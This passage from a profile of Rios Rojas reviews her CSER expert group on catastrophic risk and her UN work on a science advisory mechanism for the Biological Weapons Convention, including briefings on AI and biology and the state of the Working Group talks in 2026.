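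The members first met in person on 10 October 2022, at a two-day workshop she hosted in Cambridge, according to CSER's *GCR-Science Policy Interface Workshop (Closed Event)*. Fifteen members and five guests attended. On the first day they discussed one another's current work, including green bonds, African perspectives on disaster, and a grant proposal for "safer refuges" in a global catastrophe. On the second day they drafted policy recommendations. For each one they had to define the problem, suggest up to three improvements, name the obstacles, and identify a particular organisation or event through which it could succeed. They then discussed whether the ideas would work in the Global South.

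Rios Rojas and colleagues single out two proposals. The first was to train public officials with teaching material on catastrophic risk written by professionals from the Global South. The second was to appoint a Chief Risk Officer in the UN Secretary-General's office, who would devote 80% of the job to preventing catastrophes and 20% to mitigating them. The officer would track the risks through a kind of alarm system and connect them with existing work on climate, disasters and education. The group planned to write a one-page case, find sponsors among states such as Finland, South Korea, South Africa and Canada, and take the case to the High-Level Advisory Board.

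The draft is commendably specific about how to get the post created, but less convincing about what the officer could change. It defines the problem as a lack of national and multinational institutional capacity, and an official in New York can do little about the national part. The post would be at director level, and a director could hardly give orders to other UN agencies. A reader of the Simon Institute's review questioned whether the UN matters much, noting that New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, did not come out of a UN framework. The BWC is perhaps a counterexample, but the point is a fair challenge to a group that spent so much of its time on UN processes.

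### The evidence for its results

In its introduction to the report, CSER credits the group with raising awareness of catastrophic risks beyond academia, building trust between academic and policy members, identifying weak points in research and policy, and amplifying views from the Global South. The group assessed itself, mostly through a July 2022 survey of its members.

Twenty of the 31 replied. Nearly a third of respondents disagreed with the rest about whether the monthly meetings were a good way to build trust and a shared understanding, and a similar share disagreed about whether the group was helping them in their work. Those who did not reply were probably less engaged. The organisers also asked respondents to name the colleagues they had worked with, which probably discouraged blunt criticism.

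The claim about awareness rests largely on members sharing knowledge with each other, and CSER had picked them because most already worked on some kind of risk. There is a little outside evidence from the Simon Institute, which had helped to run the first workshop. It reported that afterwards UNDRR and the International Science Council wanted to understand catastrophic risks better, and that some participants were thinking of moving their careers towards the subject. But the institute was asking donors for about $4 million in the same review, and described its estimates of its own impact as educated guesses.

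The group heard views from the Global South through members from Latin America, the Caribbean, Asia and South Africa, and people from several of these regions co-wrote the report. But the group had only one African member, and the report does not identify any decision that changed because of what members from the Global South said.

The group's most concrete result was joint work with the UN. CSER's *A Science Policy Interface for GCR* says that members worked with UNDRR, the Secretary-General's office, the UN University and the BWC. They also commented on each other's grant proposals and on a database of policy ideas that one member had built. Some of the UN work might have happened anyway, since two members worked for UNDRR and one in the Secretary-General's office.

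The best-documented influence on the UN in this period did not depend on the group. The Simon Institute reports that the philosopher Toby Ord and staff from CSER and the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, helped to get existential risk into *Our Common Agenda* through personal contacts in the Secretary-General's office. That document appeared the month before the group's first workshop. It also proposed a UN global risk report, so that idea, which members discussed in May 2022, did not come from the group. The UN has since issued the first such report, based on responses from more than 1,100 people in 136 countries, according to IISD, a sustainable development institute.

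Rios Rojas and colleagues do not trace any change in policy to the group. CSER calls the interface "one tool among many" and says it would be naive to expect it to solve global problems alone. Two workshops and five meetings also gave the group little time to change a treaty. Rios Rojas and colleagues claim to have "very successfully" created a setting in which people could form relationships and rethink their assumptions, which is plausible but very hard to disprove.

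### After February 2023

Funding for the group ended in February 2023, the month the report came out. Rios Rojas and colleagues closed the report with an appeal for sponsors, but there is no sign that one came forward or that the group met again. CSER now presents the group's method as a tool for others who want to build something similar.

Some of the collaboration lasted longer. In September 2023, UNDRR, the International Science Council, CSER and the Simon Institute published *Hazards with escalation potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood et al., 2023), a report on what drives global catastrophes. Three of its seven authors, Maxime Stauffer, Konrad Seifert and Lalitha Sundaram, had belonged to the expert group. Rios Rojas was not an author. The four institutions then worked together on another report for UNDRR and the Council. The expert group may well have strengthened these ties, but at least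 one predated it. The Simon Institute had brought Sundaram to Geneva to speak at a BWC meeting in the summer of 2021, before the first workshop.

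## Work on the Biological Weapons Convention at the United Nations

By April 2024, about a year after the expert group's funding ended, Rios Rojas was a Political Affairs Officer in the BWC's Implementation Support Unit. The unit, part of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), is based in Geneva and serves the states party to the treaty. Her start date isn't public, but it was most likely in 2023 or early 2024. She was still in the post on 5 February 2026, when she moderated an online session on AI, according to *Navigating frontier artificial intelligence* (2026) from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), and there is no sign that she has left since.

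Rios Rojas already knew the treaty from the Pathways handbook and from her expert group, which had discussed a scientific advisory body for it. That body has since become the main theme of her public work at the UN.

### What the support unit does

The BWC has 188 states parties, according to UNRCPD's *50 Years of the BWC*, but no organisation to check that they comply. The support unit is closer to a secretariat, which prepares the meetings, publishes the documents and helps states that have few specialists of their own. Richard Guthrie, who covers BWC meetings for non-governmental observers, reports in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that the unit circulated a new version of the negotiating text most nights during the week of the session in August 2026. Its sponsorship programme also brought 33 experts from developing countries to the session, funded by five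 governments and the EU.

The unit also collects data that the UN General Assembly calls on states to submit by 15 April each year. These submissions, known as confidence-building measures, cover matters such as high-containment laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. Until 2021, no more than half of states submitted data in any year. The unit has no formal capacity to summarise or compare the submissions, so each government has to do that itself, and it is unclear how many do. The unit cannot inspect laboratories or rule that a state has broken the treaty.

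*The Biological Weapons Convention* (Rios Rojas, 2024), a presentation from November 2024, compares the support unit's staff with those of the nuclear-test-ban organisation, the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The atomic agency employs about 2,500 people, while the support unit had three regular posts until the 2022 Review Conference added a fourth. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the other three bodies run inspections or monitoring stations, which states have never agreed to for biology. But four people would struggle to follow all of modern biology even if states asked them to.

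In a newer profile, the Policy Center for the New South credits Rios Rojas with helping to "shape multilateral negotiations", bringing new bioscience into treaty discussions, and brokering partnerships. The first claim probably overstates her role, since governments negotiate and decide, and an officer in the unit has no vote. She can influence negotiations in smaller ways, by choosing which experts diplomats hear and by explaining approaches used in other treaties.

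### The April 2024 presentation

On 25 April 2024, Rios Rojas spoke at a webinar meant to help states think, between formal meetings, about a scientific advisory mechanism. The Friends of the Chair, diplomats who each lead the talks on one topic, organised it with UNIDIR and UNODA, according to the InterAcademy Partnership (2024), a network of science academies. In *The role of scientific advice in multilateral disarmament*, Rios Rojas (2024) offered examples from elsewhere as "food for thought" and did not recommend any of them.

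Rios Rojas began with the UN Secretary-General's report on how science and technology affect international security. The first edition, in 1990, relied on individual experts, who each wrote a paper on the military potential of developments in one field, such as space technology or biotechnology. This method is cheap, but it gives states separate opinions and no standing group to reconcile them or answer follow-up questions.

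The OPCW has such a group in its Scientific Advisory Board. According to UNIDIR (2026), the board's 25 members serve in a personal capacity, not as government representatives. For narrower subjects, the board sets up temporary working groups that combine its members with outside specialists. Rios Rojas used the group on biotoxins as her example. Toxins are poisons that living things produce, and both the chemical and biological weapons treaties cover them. The EU funded the group, which had a two-year mandate and five subgroups. It met seven times, four of them online, to answer seven questions from the OPCW's Director-General, including which toxins mattered most for building the capacity to investigate alleged attacks. It then reported to the board.

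The OPCW's model was probably the most useful for her audience, because the experts knew exactly what to answer, for whom and by when. It is harder to copy than it looks, because the OPCW has a Director-General who can ask the questions and a large technical staff who can use the answers. The BWC has neither, so a biological equivalent would have to take its questions from 188 governments.

Her third example, the nuclear-test-ban organisation, uses science to detect violations. Its monitoring stations around the world send measurements over a dedicated communications network to a data centre for analysis. It also prepares for on-site inspections and runs a conference series to find better methods. Instruments can detect a nuclear explosion from far away because it shakes the ground and can release radioactive material, but work on a pathogen produces no such signal. A laboratory developing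 a weapon may look much like one developing a vaccine. The BWC could easily hold similar conferences, but it could not rely on a similar monitoring network to detect violations.

For small arms, she showed a proposal for an open-ended technical expert group, which any state could join. The group would study problems such as 3D-printed and polymer weapons, help narrow the technological gap between states, and look for ways to strengthen existing agreements on tracing guns. It did not yet exist, so diplomats could learn from the example how to write a mandate, but not whether the arrangement worked.

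She then said that scientific input already reached the BWC through review conferences, annual meetings, expert meetings, national contact points and an international conference held before the 2022 review. She also listed Youth for Biosecurity, a fellowship programme that the support unit runs. UNODA staff have helped young participants draft recommendations to the states parties, though it is not clear how much of this work is hers. She listed separately what might come later, including a science review mechanism and a verification mechanism.

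The expert meetings had not worked very well. *Exploring Science and Technology Review Mechanisms Under the Biological Weapons Convention* (Revill, Anand and Persi Paoli, 2021) cites complaints from the InterAcademy Partnership. States fixed the topics up to five years ahead, non-specialists took up too much of the discussion, and invited scientists found it hard to explain what a scientific advance meant for the treaty. Specific questions from governments went unanswered.

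Her last slide quotes, without naming the source, a passage arguing that states may first need to agree on why they want a review, whom it is for and how they will use its advice. The passage comes from the executive summary of the report by Revill and colleagues. UNIDIR produced that report in a joint project with the German government and the support unit, so her own office had helped to pay for or organise it. The point is sensible, because a government that wants early warning of threats needs a different body from one that wants help gaining access to new vaccines.

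### The proposed science mechanism

The treaty already requires its review conferences to take new science into account. The dispute is over who should do the work between conferences, which happen roughly every five years. Revill and colleagues surveyed the states parties for their report, and 39 of the 42 that replied wanted a systematic review. These replies may not represent the whole membership, because 141 states parties did not reply and the Western Group supplied 17 of the answers, far more than its share of the membership. The respondents also disagreed about who should sit on the reviewing body, with 23 preferring limited membership and 12 preferring a body open to all.

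The current proposal is meant to satisfy both camps. *Strengthening science and technology under the Biological Weapons Convention* (Forman, Stevance and Popovici, 2025), a paper for the International Science Council, describes its two main parts. Any state could send scientists to a Review Group, which would examine developments and contribute evidence. A Reporting Committee of up to 25 people, drawn from that group, would turn the material into a report with recommendations. Temporary working groups could bring in outside specialists. States would pay through their regular contributions, supplemented by voluntary ones, and each review conference would decide whether to renew the mandate.

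The body would only advise, and could not tell a government to stop an experiment. It could explain what a new technique makes possible, how useful it might be for detecting disease, or what a proposed verification measure could realistically find.

In her November 2024 slides, Rios Rojas argued for the mechanism more directly than she had in April. She said it would help states that cannot follow the latest science themselves, and that independent advice could expose loopholes and increase trust. There is decent support for the first argument, since most governments evidently depend on what a few others choose to tell them. Forman and colleagues found that only twelve states and the Non-Aligned Movement submitted papers on science or scientific advice between the 2016 and 2022 review conferences. From August 2023 to the time they wrote, five states had submitted eight such papers.

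She also claimed that a lack of up-to-date scientific advice had delayed agreement on critical issues such as the regulation of dual-use technologies, which have both peaceful and harmful uses. Her slides give no example, and a lack of advice is a doubtful explanation for the larger deadlocks. Forman and colleagues, who favour the mechanism, point out that the BWC is a political agreement and that diplomats there do not mainly debate science. The convention defines a biological weapon by purpose as well as by organism, and a panel of biologists has no special insight into a foreign government's intentions.

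Another weakness is that national governments carry out the treaty, and international advisory bodies often have little access to them. Forman and colleagues cite a 2021 index in which 183 of 195 countries had no national oversight of the most worrying dual-use research. A good report from the experts would not create that oversight, but it might help an official who already wants to. That seems a fair reason to set up the body, though not to expect very much from it.

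### The talks up to December 2026

The 2022 Review Conference created the Working Group that is negotiating the mechanism. The group's mandate also covers verification, national laws, international cooperation and several other subjects. States urged the group to finish before the end of 2025 if possible, according to the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), but it missed that date. In February 2026 the Russian delegation was still calling the discussion a "first reading" of the text, a description the chair firmly rejected, according to CBW Events' *Slow progress at the Eighth Session and some reflections on science advice* (2026).

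The August session made better progress, at least on science. After it, the main points stood roughly as follows.

| Part of the science mechanism | Position after August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Reports | Provisional agreement on a yearly report to states and a five-year compilation for the review conference |
| Temporary working groups | Provisional agreement that states may set them up for a fixed time |
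| Reporting Committee | Provisional agreement on its composition and on filling vacancies |
| Choice of experts | The US stood alone outside a consensus on wording about geography and gender |
| Conflicts of interest | No settled answer on what to do if an expert fails to declare one |
| Decisions by consensus | Set aside because states disagreed too strongly |
| Powers of the annual meeting of states | Also set aside |

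If a committee must reach consensus on every sentence, one member can weaken or block its advice, and a government may put pressure on that member even when they serve as an individual. The OPCW's experience suggests a way to avoid this. UNIDIR reports that speakers at a meeting it held with the support unit alongside the August session said that openly recording a disagreement in the final report could be more useful than hiding it. This might not reassure states that fear being outvoted.

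Most of the other obstacles have little to do with scientific advice. States are negotiating the science body together with a second mechanism, for international cooperation on the peaceful uses of biology, and have deliberately made the two texts mirror each other. Many developing countries care most about cooperation, including access to equipment that exporting states sometimes refuse to sell them, while exporters want to keep control over such sales. In August the US objected to letting donors that are not parties to the treaty, such as the EU, pay into the cooperation fund, and the Netherlands said it would be unlikely to contribute if the EU could not. Disputes over export licences or a trust fund can therefore delay the science body, which is the strongest evidence that better scientific advice would not have unblocked the talks.

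CBW Events reports the unit's calculation that states had agreed 93.5% of the draft, formally or informally, by the end of the August session. The figure is encouraging, but even formal agreement on a paragraph lapses if states reject the whole, and delegations had left the most difficult passages until last. Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions, although the American interventions show that they were not the only obstacle. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic about a deal but warned that without one the process "risks imploding".

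The group's last scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, with five working days to finish. In a video message that day, Secretary-General António Guterres said that the treaty still had no permanent body to assess science, no dedicated mechanism for cooperation and no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). If the group agreed on a text in December, it would go to the next review conference, in 2027. The chair, Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer of Brazil, had already suggested letting that conference put parts of the text into effect immediately, because they could otherwise have to wait until the following conference in 2032.

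### AI and biology

In her November 2024 slides, Rios Rojas gave two reasons why the treaty mattered that year. Covid-19 had shown how much damage a disease could do, and AI was developing exponentially. Under AI she listed biological design tools, generative models, large language models and cloud labs, which had also appeared in the 2020 horizon scan.

A year later the support unit and UNIDIR began a series of online briefings for diplomats, scientists and others who work on the treaty. UNIDIR's *Technical Briefs series on emerging technologies and the Biological Weapons Convention* describes the aim as turning technical trends into policy options for the Working Group and a possible review mechanism. The briefings do a little of the work of the permanent body that states are still arguing over.

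Rios Rojas moderated the opening session, on AI tools for designing molecules and biological systems, on 26 November 2025. UNIDIR's *How can the Biological Weapons Convention address the dual-use challenges* (2025) lists four panellists, including Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and Geoffrey Otim, founder of SynBio Africa. They discussed what the tools could do, how people might misuse them and what governments were doing about it, then made recommendations. A session on cybersecurity in biology followed on 4 December. UNIDIR's *Cyberbiosecurity* (2025) lists other staff as the contacts for that session, so Rios Rojas is evidently not solely responsible for the series.

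The February 2026 session, on frontier AI, was more clearly about governance. Its speakers came from the EU's AI Office, the Future of Life Institute, the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI and the University of Cambridge. Each was supposed to connect a problem with a practical response. Subjects included rules that tighten as a system's risk rises, and oversight that begins before harm occurs. The organisers also wanted to protect peaceful research, which is important to countries that suspect new security rules will be another reason to deny them technology.

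The treaty's central ban appears to cover biological weapons designed with AI. Revill and colleagues note that the BWC defines biological weapons by intent and so covers methods that nobody foresaw in 1972. The harder problem is that the treaty binds states, while companies and universities build most of the AI tools. Diplomats can agree on what governments ought to do about those developers, but each government then has to pass and enforce its own laws.

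At another event that UNIDIR and the unit held in August 2026, speakers presented RAND's graded risk scale for AI-enabled biological tools, which is meant to identify the dangerous ones early without restricting the rest. They also discussed an open-source system for screening orders of synthetic DNA, and a World Health Organization questionnaire that helps a country find gaps in its own rules. These tools could be useful whether or not the Working Group succeeds. UNIDIR's account does not name Rios Rojas, so she should not get personal credit for them.

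### Speaking as an official

It is difficult to tell from this work what Rios Rojas herself thinks states should do. As a moderator, her role is to ask questions and leave the recommendations to the panel. In April 2024 she set out options for delegations with conflicting positions, and her unit has to serve all of them.

In the November 2024 slides, she went further, calling a science mechanism "a critical first step towards a new vision for the BWC". The ideas she listed for that vision included real-time information sharing, networks of prepared laboratories, and on-site investigations and inspections. She presented these as suggestions and told her audience that the decisions lay with their governments. Inspections are a sensitive subject because negotiations on a binding protocol to strengthen the treaty collapsed in 2001, and states still disagree about whether any new verification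 measures should be legally binding. The slides bear her UN title and the unit's contact details, so not every line can be taken as her personal belief.

Her official presentations fit the global monitoring she called for at the UN in 2021, when she was free to speak for herself. She probably believes in the mechanism she now explains to diplomats, but her earlier work is better evidence of that than the presentations are.

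Outside the UN, she is also a fellow of the International Science Council, according to a newer World Science Forum biography that does not give a start date. The fellowship honours people who promote science and its use in public life. It is separate from the expert group that the Council set up in August 2024 to advise the BWC talks, and that group's 2025 paper does not list her among its authors, contributors or reviewers. The group's members could urge states to create a scientific body, which an official who has to work with all 188 of them could not easily do.
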